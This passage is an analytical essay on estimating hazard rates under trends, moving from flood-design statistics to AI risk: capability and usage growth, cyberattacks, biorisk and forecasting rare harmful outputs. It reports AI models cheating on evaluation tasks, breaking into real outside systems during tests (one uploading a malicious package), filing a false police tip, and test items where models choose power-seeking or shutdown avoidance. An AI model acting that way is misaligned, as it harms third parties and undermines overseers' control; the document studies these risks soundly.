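Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, object to both definitions. The average wait depends on what happens long after a structure has gone out of use. As an extreme case, the path that rises and then falls has a 91% chance of never producing an event, so its average wait is infinite. The path that keeps doubling has an average wait of 8.6 years, even though the two are equally dangerous for the first five years. When the rate changes, the average is also a poor guide to how widely the possible waiting times vary.

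Counting the events expected during the window avoids projections into the distant future, but it fixes the level of risk. If engineers design a dike for the flood they expect once during its lifetime (Λ = 1), the chance of at least one such flood is always about 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. Rootzén and Katz point out that this chance is completely unacceptable if the flood would be a catastrophe.

### The design life level

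Their alternative is to state the period and the acceptable probability separately. The *design life level* is the event size whose chance of being exceeded during a structure's whole service life is a chosen small number. If G₁(x) is the chance that the highest water level in the first year is no greater than x, G₂(x) the same chance for the second year, and so on up to year H, the design life level is the x that satisfies

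G₁(x) × G₂(x) × … × G_H(x) = 1 − p

Each year has its own curve, so the formula can handle any trend. It assumes the years are independent, as the simple return-period formula does.

Rootzén and Katz illustrate it with an imaginary dike. Yearly maximum water levels follow a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution with a shape parameter of 0.1. The location and scale parameters both start at 1 metre in 2015 and rise by 2 millimetres a year. The table gives the height the dike needs and shows how much the average wait depends on whether the trend continues after the dike's service life.

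| Service life | Chance of flooding | Height needed | Height if there were no trend | Average wait if the trend continues | Average wait if the trend stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2064 | 5% | 11.5 m | 10.9 m | 251 years | 788 years |
| 2015–2064 | 1% | 15.2 m | 14.4 m | 431 years | 3,839 years |
| 2065–2114 | 5% | 12.6 m | 10.9 m | 262 years | 1,008 years |

If engineers ignored the trend and built the first dike to 10.9 metres, its chance of flooding over fifty years would be about 6.5% instead of 5%. This error is tolerable because the trend is gradual. The dike that enters service in 2065 needs another 1.1 metres for the same protection, so an assessor needs to know which years a window covers as well as how many.

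Like the thirty-year total in American law, a single probability for the whole service life does not show when the danger arises. Rootzén and Katz give the example of warm winters in Fort Collins, Colorado, where there is a 10% chance that the temperature will stay above 24°F (−4°C) throughout at least one winter between 2021 and 2100. The chance for a single winter is negligible in 2021 but 2.1% in 2100. They therefore recommend plotting the probability for each year alongside the total. They also describe a stricter version of the design life level, which limits the risk in the worst single year. Under this version, the first dike must be 12.0 metres high to keep the chance of flooding below 0.1% in every year.

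### When the simple formula still serves

Not every trend calls for these methods. *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends* (Calvani and Perona, 2026) works out when engineers can keep using the ordinary return period, the inverse of an event's probability in the current year, and update it as that probability changes. The return period can change by at most one year per year in most of the paper's illustrations, and by at most 0.05 years per year in the strictest case tested. In that strictest case, the updated return period was within about 5% of the average wait from the full formula.

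The condition also limits how far ahead engineers can look when events are becoming more frequent. With yearly data, a return period cannot fall below one year. If it starts at 25 years and shortens by one year every year, it reaches that minimum after 24 years, and the method stops working.

When a hazard grows, its return period shrinks each year by roughly the return period multiplied by the hazard's annual growth rate. If floods become 1% more frequent each year, the return period of a 10-year flood shrinks by about a tenth of a year annually, while that of a 1,000-year flood shrinks by about ten years. A trend that barely affects estimates for common events can therefore badly distort estimates for rare ones. In the dike example, 11.5 metres is a 1,300-year flood at the start, and its return period falls by about 15 years in the first year. The simple formula gives an average wait of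 1,300 years, but the average wait is 251 years if the trend continues.

The hazard that doubles every year is far outside these limits. Its return period drops by 500 years in the first year, from 1,000 to 500, which is 500 times the limit used in most of the illustrations. To stay within that limit, a 1,000-year hazard could grow by no more than about 0.1% a year.

Calvani and Perona recommend their shortcut mainly because the full formula for the average wait has infinitely many terms, and an accurate answer may need a thousand of them. This reason is weaker for an assessor who wants the probability of harm within a fixed window, because the calculation for a ten-year window uses only ten yearly probabilities.

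### Should assessors assume a trend at all?

The mathematics is easy given a growth rate, but hydrologists have argued for almost twenty years about whether anyone can supply one. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008), in *Stationarity is dead*, asserted that climate change had become so large and widespread that water planners should no longer assume stationarity by default. This mattered because the world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, much of it meant to last decades. Milly and colleagues complained that planners knew about climate change but had been slow to change their methods.

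Montanari and Koutsoyiannis, in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, replied that stationarity was "immortal". They accepted that the environment was changing but objected to the idea that a model with a trend is automatically better. Such a model has more parameters to estimate from the same data, which makes its estimates more scattered. If the trend is right, the estimates are closer to the truth on average, but the scatter can add more error than the correction removes. If the trend is wrong, the estimates are also further from the truth on average.

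Suppose an assessor counts 20 incidents of some kind in one year and 30 in the next. The best estimate of growth is 50% a year. But if incidents occur independently, chance alone gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15% a year to a rise of 164%. Extended over ten years, the estimate becomes a 58-fold rise, with an interval from a fivefold fall to a 16,000-fold rise. An assessor who reported only the 58-fold rise would hide this uncertainty.

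Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, tested this concern on three American rivers that earlier researchers had used to demonstrate trend models. When they added confidence intervals and allowed for doubts about the form of the trend, they found that these models may be no more accurate in practice. A badly chosen trend can give physically impossible results. They advised keeping a stationary model when the form of the trend is uncertain, with error margins wide enough to allow for the long runs of high or low years that many rivers have without any lasting change.

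Such runs can be mistaken for lasting trends. The review *Nonstationary weather and water extremes* (Slater, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) warns that a shift lasting thirty years may turn out to be temporary in a hundred-year record. An analyst can also create an apparent trend by starting the record in a quiet period or ending it in a busy one.

The critics are right that a short record cannot establish a growth rate, but that does not make it safe to assume zero growth. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a hazard will stay at 0.1% a year and a 10% chance that it will double every year. Averaging the two gives a two-year probability of 0.22%, close enough to the 0.20% for a constant rate that the assessor can ignore the possible growth. Over ten years the average is 8.6%, more than eight times the 1.0% for a constant rate, and almost all of that risk comes from the possibility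 that the hazard doubles every year.

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis could fairly object that the 10% is only an opinion, so the assessor should label it as one and show how changing it affects the result. But an assessor who leaves the trend out is also expressing an opinion, that the chance of rapid growth is close to zero. Wider error margins around a constant rate solve this only if they include the growing path.

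The two camps agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis accept a trend if it has a known mechanism and there is reliable information about its future course. For instance, hydrologists who know how much of a river basin has been paved can include the effect in their model. Slater and colleagues similarly argue that trend models are useful mainly when there are good reasons to suspect physically plausible and predictable causes. On this view, forecasters who see a rising count of events should look for a cause before projecting that the rise will continue.

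An assessor needs to know how the cause of a hazard's past growth might change, as well as what that cause was. Read and Vogel mention the increase in earthquakes that followed the underground injection of wastewater from oil and gas drilling. The mechanism is physical and well documented, so an assessor could not defend using a constant rate from the years before injection began. But the future rate depends on how much wastewater companies inject, and they or their regulators can change that within months. The assessor would do better to calculate the window probability for several plausible injection plans than to extrapolate from past growth.

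The same approach works when it is uncertain for other reasons how the cause will change. Rootzén and Katz advise engineers to vary the assumed trend and see how much the answer changes, to accept less risk when it changes a lot, and to design structures that can be strengthened later. An assessor comparing harms can likewise check whether the ranking stays the same under slow growth, fast growth and growth that stops. Flood statistics cannot show whether anyone knows enough about the causes of AI hazards to narrow this range.

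## How fast AI hazards are growing

Three things can change how often an AI harm occurs: what AI systems can do, how much people use them, and how good the defences are. For a harm that can occur each time someone uses a system, the three multiply:

hazard rate = uses per year × chance of harm per use without defences × share of harms that defences fail to stop

Suppose in one year use quadruples, better models raise the chance of harm per use by 50%, and better defences halve the share of harms that get through. The hazard rate then triples (4 × 1.5 × 0.5). Researchers often measure capability and use but rarely measure defences, so trends in the first two don't directly give a hazard's growth rate.

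### Capability

METR's task-length measure is the best-known gauge of what AI systems can do. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR timed skilled professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and reads the model's task length off a curve that shows how success falls as tasks get longer.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about sevenfold per year. On an older, smaller set of tasks, the doubling time was 165 days, or 4.6-fold per year. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the new set and estimated how long the others would take.

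There is no reliable figure for the newest models. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its test set has too few tasks that long. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. According to R&D World, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, which is METR's normal practice, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

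The growth rate is more dependable than the task lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every task's time by the same factor does not affect the growth rate, but an error that grows with task difficulty would. METR might have made such an error if it gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

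Equal growth in task length can also reflect unequal growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

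Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. METR's measure is probably a better guide to breaking into software, which resembles its test tasks, than to harms that require months of work inside a real organisation.

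### Is progress speeding up?

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

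METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. The public cannot properly check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

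Both findings could be right, since they concern different companies and different indexes. Google DeepMind's result still shows steady growth, so it doesn't support holding hazard rates constant in an assessment.

### Why capability growth is not hazard growth

A sevenfold increase in task length does not make a harmful task seven times as likely to succeed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes METR's curve as

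chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where t is the time the task would take a person, h is the task length that the model completes half the time, and β controls how quickly success falls with length. (The "hazard" in Zhao's title is the rate at which an agent fails as it works through a task, not the rate of harm to people.) The table uses a β of 0.8, as in one of Zhao's illustrations, and supposes that h grows from 10 to 69 hours in a year, in line with METR's trend.

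| Time the harmful task would take a person | Success now | Success a year later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% | 97% | 1.1 times |
| 40 hours | 25% | 61% | 2.4 times |
| 1,000 hours | 2.5% | 11% | 4.3 times |

Better models are hardly more likely to succeed at tasks that current models can already do. If harms from those tasks become more common, the cause is probably more use or weaker defences. Better models raise the chance of success most on the hardest tasks, but even there it grows more slowly than the length of the tasks models can complete.

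The curve also averages over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a measured task length of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who can retry would probably complete most of the mixed tasks too, so the risk could be higher than a 50% success rate suggests. But the average doesn't show whether a particular dangerous task is among those the model always fails.

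Someone also has to attempt the harm. In a loss of control, the AI system itself would have to act against people's intentions, and METR's measure does not show how often a system would do that.

### Use

The research group Epoch AI estimates growth in use mainly from chip sales. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times, but newer chips run agents more efficiently than their raw speed suggests. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

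AI use is probably close to capacity at present. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, so companies have little reason to leave chips idle. The number of tasks could still grow faster or more slowly than capacity, depending on whether people switch to smaller or larger models.

Other measures of use give very different rates. Near-daily AI use has more than doubled, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports much faster growth in OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay. A year of monthly doubling would be a 4,000-fold increase, which is possible for one group starting from a low level but not for the whole world. The number of regular users is the better guide to harms that come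 from conversations, such as bad medical advice, while the capacity to run agents is the better guide to harms by agents working on their own.

None of these rates can last through a long assessment window. Growth of 4.6 times a year compounds to 21 times in two years, about 2,000 times in five and 4 million times in ten, and chip factories and power stations could not keep up. The estimates also combine harmful and harmless use. Use by criminals could grow faster than everyone else's if cheap models suit them especially well, or more slowly if AI companies get better at banning criminals.

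### Defences

Defences are the least measured of the three. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Testers can measure whether a particular safeguard stops a particular attack, but they cannot yet measure how quickly society's defences as a whole are improving.

Better AI can also weaken a defence that has not changed. Software companies protect users by publishing patches, but an attacker can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, used patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser. Each attack cost about $1,000. The test shows that the delay between writing a patch and installing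 it has become more dangerous, though not how often criminals build attacks this way.

### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Cyberattacks are frequent enough for a rough test of whether an AI-related hazard occurs at a constant rate. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models.

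Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (2026) that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. A constant rate of 200 a month would produce about 107 reports in 16 days. If the reports were independent, chance would rarely move that number by more than 20 or so. An assessor who used the spring rate for October would have underestimated the number of reports in those 16 days by a factor of almost eight.

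But the reports may not be independent. If hackers break into one supplier that stores data for 700 companies, the regulator could receive 700 reports of a single attack. Investigators also think that many of the breaches involved AI but have not shown how many. Not every count rose. Epoch AI's data on cyber incidents, which Stewart linked to in early October, are labelled "cyber incidents flat since Fable 5", a reference to one of Anthropic's models. Those data came out before most of the autumn attacks, so they do not contradict the Japanese figures, but they suggest that the rise did not follow directly from the release of a more capable model.

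The Japanese series is also too short to establish a growth rate. An eightfold rise in about six months would become roughly sixtyfold in a year if it continued at the same pace. But it could equally be a one-time jump to a new level after criminals adopted a new set of tools. These two explanations imply very different numbers of breaches over the next ten years, and two data points are too few to tell which is right.

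The National Cyber Security Centre judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This suggests the increase came mainly from more attempts, and an organisation with good defences may face little more risk than before. The autumn's growth in simple attacks on poorly protected companies is also weak evidence about how fast the risk of catastrophic attacks is growing, because an attack that shut down a national power grid, for example, would have to get past good defences.

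### Models that broke out of tests

Some incidents in 2026 were of a kind that a record ending in 2024 would not have contained. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

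Other companies had similar incidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). METR investigated how agents behaved in another incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

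Even if Google's case counts only once, there were at least seven incidents. An assessor at the end of 2024 had two years of mass use without such an event. By the rule for records with no events, the 95% upper limit on the rate was then 1.5 a year. A constant rate of 1.5 would produce seven or more in a year only about once in a thousand years. This somewhat overstates the evidence against a constant rate, because Anthropic's four incidents had a common cause and the first disclosures may have led other companies to look harder. The incidents are still difficult to reconcile with one.

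Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argue in *「超知能」近づく？* (2026) that the year's hacking incidents were essentially security failures, and that talk of runaway models shifts responsibility from companies to their products. They are right that proper isolation would have prevented the break-ins that Anthropic described. But weaker models with the same accidental internet connection would have been much less able to break into anything. The hazard rose because models became more capable and containment did not improve enough to match. Companies can improve containment much faster than they can reverse the growth in capability.

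### Danger per month and danger per step

Some dangers depend on how many new models developers build, not on how many months pass. Gan separates the two for an irreversible loss of control, using a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *State hazard* is the danger of having a model of a given capability in operation, and it accrues every month. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how much capability developers add, not on how long they take to add it. Gan combines them as

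hazard per month = [h + k × v] × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard per month at the current capability, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, v is the capability gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard.

Suppose reaching a certain capability involves a cumulative state hazard and a cumulative step hazard of 0.1 each. The chance of a catastrophe on the way is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. If developers take twice as long without learning anything about safety, the state hazard doubles, the step hazard stays the same, and the chance rises to 26%. Slowing down therefore reduces the danger of reaching that capability only if people use the extra time to improve their defences.

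Faster progress fits more capability steps into a fixed assessment window. If capabilities advance twice as fast, as METR found at Anthropic, a two-year window contains at least twice as much hazard from these steps, even if no single step is more dangerous than before. An assessor who expects Google DeepMind's steady pace would use a lower figure.

Gan gives a numerical scenario based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It covers the 18 months from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 75%. Gan's formulas imply the following totals for shorter windows.

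| Time since the start | Chance of catastrophe so far |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 4% |
| 12 months | 15% |
| 15 months | 29% |
| 18 months | 75% |

A one-year assessment would capture only a fifth of the 18-month risk. Without safety research, the monthly hazard would rise about 1,200-fold over the period. Safety research at its usual share of computing power would cut the final monthly hazard by a factor of nearly five, far too little to offset the growth.

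Gan emphasises that these numbers are not estimates. The steep rise near the end comes from the scenario's assumption that three-quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability range. The 75% total is also much higher than most experts would accept. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median answers were 5 to 10%. A lower total would shrink every number in the table, but most of the danger would still come in the last few months unless the assumed shape of the rise changed too.

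The distinction is also useful for other harms. Criminals can keep using a model they have downloaded even if all AI development stops, so the cyberattacks in Britain and Japan are mostly a state hazard. Break-ins during tests of new models look more like a step hazard, because developers run tests to find out what a new model will do. The two categories can overlap, since using a model can still carry a risk after developers have taken the step of creating it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model available since 2025, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

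### A jump in biological risk

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems.

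Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, which helped develop the test, checked existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025. An assessor who trusted the experts' dates would have used an annual probability of 0.3% for the next five years, which gives 1.5% over the whole period. With the capability already present, the experts' conditional estimate gives 7.3% over the same period.

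The experts also thought that safeguards could reverse most of the increase. Their median estimate fell to 0.4% a year, or 2.0% over five years, if AI companies protected their models against misuse and DNA suppliers had to screen orders and customers.

The fivefold jump to 1.5% a year may overstate the present risk. The experts were imagining a model that would arrive in the 2030s, perhaps alongside cheaper laboratory equipment and other advances that would add to the danger. The capability arrived early, without those advances. Experience cannot settle the question soon, since even at that rate there would be a 98% chance of no such epidemic between April 2025 and now.

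The estimate describes a jump in the level of hazard and doesn't imply further growth. The choice of time horizon therefore matters only if the horizon is too short to include an expected jump, or if the assessor has misdated the jump.

### Which growth rates the evidence supports

The evidence supports a higher rate of ordinary cyberattacks than in early 2026, but it does not establish a particular growth rate. An assessor could use the autumn level as a new baseline and project the next two years with and without further growth. For longer windows, the autumn figures are mainly a reason not to rely on the old baseline.

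It is reasonable to assume that use of agents will grow about 2.5 to 5 times a year for the next year or two, and accidents caused by agents would grow as fast if the accident rate per use stayed the same. Safer models could cancel much of that growth in accidents. For harms from conversations, growth of about two times a year is easier to defend, because the number of regular users has grown more slowly than the capacity to run agents.

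The best-supported estimate for engineered epidemics is a one-time rise in their likelihood of up to fivefold, based on expert judgement. Most of the uncertainty is about how much of that rise safeguards have removed. It would be a mistake to also apply METR's sevenfold annual growth in the length of software tasks AI can complete, since nobody has shown that the chance of an epidemic increases with task length.

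No one has measured a growth rate for the hazard of a permanent loss of control. Models now do things in tests that an earlier record would not include, and their capabilities are still growing, so the assumption of a constant hazard is hard to defend. But these incidents do not show how often a model would resist correction, or whether people could stop it if it did. An assessor has to compare several possible paths for the hazard and state the assumptions about capability, use and defences behind each one.

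## Counting exposure in uses instead of years

Nuclear engineers express the chance of a serious accident per *reactor-year*, meaning one reactor running for one year, and aviation engineers express the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. In both industries the danger grows with use, so a rate per calendar year would change whenever a utility opened a plant or an airline added flights. AI assessors can likewise estimate the chance of harm each time someone uses a model. They need an assessment window and a forecast of use only when they want to know how much harm to expect by a certain date.

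### Reactor-years and flight hours

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor-year. If every reactor only just met it, a country with 50 reactors would average one such accident every 200 years, and a world with 400 would average one every 25 years, even though each reactor would be equally safe in both cases.

Regulators generally want any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can test-fly a new aircraft for that long, so engineers estimate the rate by combining the failure rates of individual parts. Airline accidents cluster around take-off and landing, so a ten-hour flight is much less than ten times as dangerous as a one-hour flight. A rate per flight can therefore be more informative than a rate per hour.

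If each use has a chance p of causing a failure, independently of the others, and people use the system N times during the window, then

window probability = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

This is the formula for floods with uses in place of years. The time window affects the risk only by changing N, the number of uses. Two assessors who disagree about the five-year risk can therefore check whether they disagree about the system's reliability or about how much people will use it.

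### One failure in a billion queries

By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that volume, a failure that happens once in a billion messages happens on average 2.5 times a day, or once every 9.6 hours. If use doubles, it happens once every 4.8 hours, even though the model is no less reliable.

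The current volume is probably higher. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion for September 2026. If each user still sends as many messages as before, the total is now about 4.3 billion a day and the return period is 5.6 hours. Volume grew faster the year before. PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth* reports that weekly messages rose by more than 500% between July 2024 and July 2025, so in July 2024 the same failure would have happened at most once every 2.4 days.

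| One failure in | Return period at 2.5 billion queries a day | Return period at 5 billion a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion queries | 9.6 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 1 trillion queries | 400 days | 200 days |
| 100 trillion queries | 110 years | 55 years |

At a constant 2.5 billion queries a day, the expected number of failures of the kind in the last row reaches one after 110 years. Unlike the annual chance of a 100-year flood, which can stay the same for decades, the annual chance of such a failure rises as use grows. If use starts at the same level but doubles every year, the expected number reaches one after 6.3 years. The chance of at least one failure is then 3.9% over the first two years and 34% over the first five, compared with 1.8% and 4.5% under constant use.

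A query is also a poor unit for some harms. An AI agent may take thousands of actions in response to one query, and any of them could go wrong. Sevilla estimates that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models produce, is growing roughly tenfold a year, far faster than the number of ChatGPT users. If each action carries risk, an assessor who counts queries will underestimate how quickly the risk is growing.

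### Forecasting the worst query from a small sample

Testing alone cannot establish such low rates. If a million test queries produce no harmful answers, the earlier rule for records with no events puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about three in a million. At 2.5 billion queries a day, a rate just under that limit would produce about 7,500 harmful answers a day.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from each test by measuring the chance that a query produces a harmful answer, which they call its *elicitation probability*. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse the same request 9,999 times and comply once. If a tester tried one query with a chance of one in 10,000 and another with a chance of one in a billion, both would almost certainly be refused, even though the first is more worrying.

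Jones and colleagues then looked at the ten queries with the highest chances and estimated how much higher the chances would go in a larger sample. They first converted each chance p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

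They estimated a and b from the ten highest scores, then set the share to 1/n and solved for the score that one query in n exceeds. Converting that score back into a probability gives a forecast for the most dangerous of n queries. When the probabilities along this line are written as powers of ten, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same fraction.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has at least a 10^−6 chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10^−4 chance. The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4. Extending the line gives the last three rows of the table.

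| One query in | Has at least this chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The developer has seen no query with more than about a 0.01% chance, but should expect a million users' queries to include one with a 6.5% chance. The conversion to scores also keeps the forecast below 100%, however far the developer extends the line.

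The same line also gives forecasts of the share of queries whose chance of producing a harmful answer exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%, and of the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each of n queries once. The second chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. For example, a million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

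### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested for misuse and misaligned actions, mostly in versions of Anthropic's Claude. For misuse, they measured whether models would give harmful information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For misaligned actions, they used multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's own data elsewhere. They varied the background instructions a business might give the model and measured how often it chose that option.

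They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against samples up to a thousand times larger. They also compared their method, which uses only the highest scores in a sample, with a log-normal curve fitted to the whole sample. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Error using the ten highest scores | Error using the log-normal curve |
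|---|---|---|
| Misuse: chance for the most dangerous query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a chosen level | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: share of instructions that lead to one | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The method is clearly better than fitting the whole sample, as flood engineers would expect, but its errors are still large for a calendar forecast. If the estimated rate is wrong by 1.3 orders of magnitude, a failure expected once a month could happen every day and a half or every twenty months.

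Some forecasts were also much worse than the averages suggest. For the most dangerous query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. It is somewhat reassuring that the method underestimated the danger only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

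Most of the misuse tests calculated the chance of one particular harmful answer, which takes little computation but leaves out other wordings of it. A smaller and more realistic test sampled full answers and accepted other wordings. In that test, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer. The questions about misaligned actions are weaker evidence, because a model that picks an option in a quiz might act differently when doing real work.

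Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, because this requires only a slightly longer line on a logarithmic scale. Yet going from 1,000 test queries to one day of ChatGPT messages is an extrapolation of more than six orders of magnitude, twice as far as any they checked. Hydrologists found that curves which fit the same floods equally well diverged further out, and a trend fitted to ten points could also bend beyond them. Unlike hydrologists, who cannot collect another thousand years of rainfall data on demand, AI developers can run a larger sample to check whether the trend continues.

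Developers can also keep checking after release. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability in real use and forecasting how much longer the model can run at low risk. A developer could state that forecast as a number of queries, such as ten billion before the next review. If use grew faster than expected, the review would come sooner.

### Measuring very small chances

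The forecasts depend on accurate estimates of the chance that a single query gets a harmful answer, and measuring a chance of one in 10,000 by repetition means asking the same question tens of thousands of times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number of samples needed by using *importance sampling*. They altered a model so that it gave harmful answers more often and sampled answers from the altered version. They then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so a harmful answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often counts as a thousandth of an answer. The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's chance of giving a harmful answer.

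This matched the results of brute-force repetition while using only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate chances of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to a model's internal workings, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

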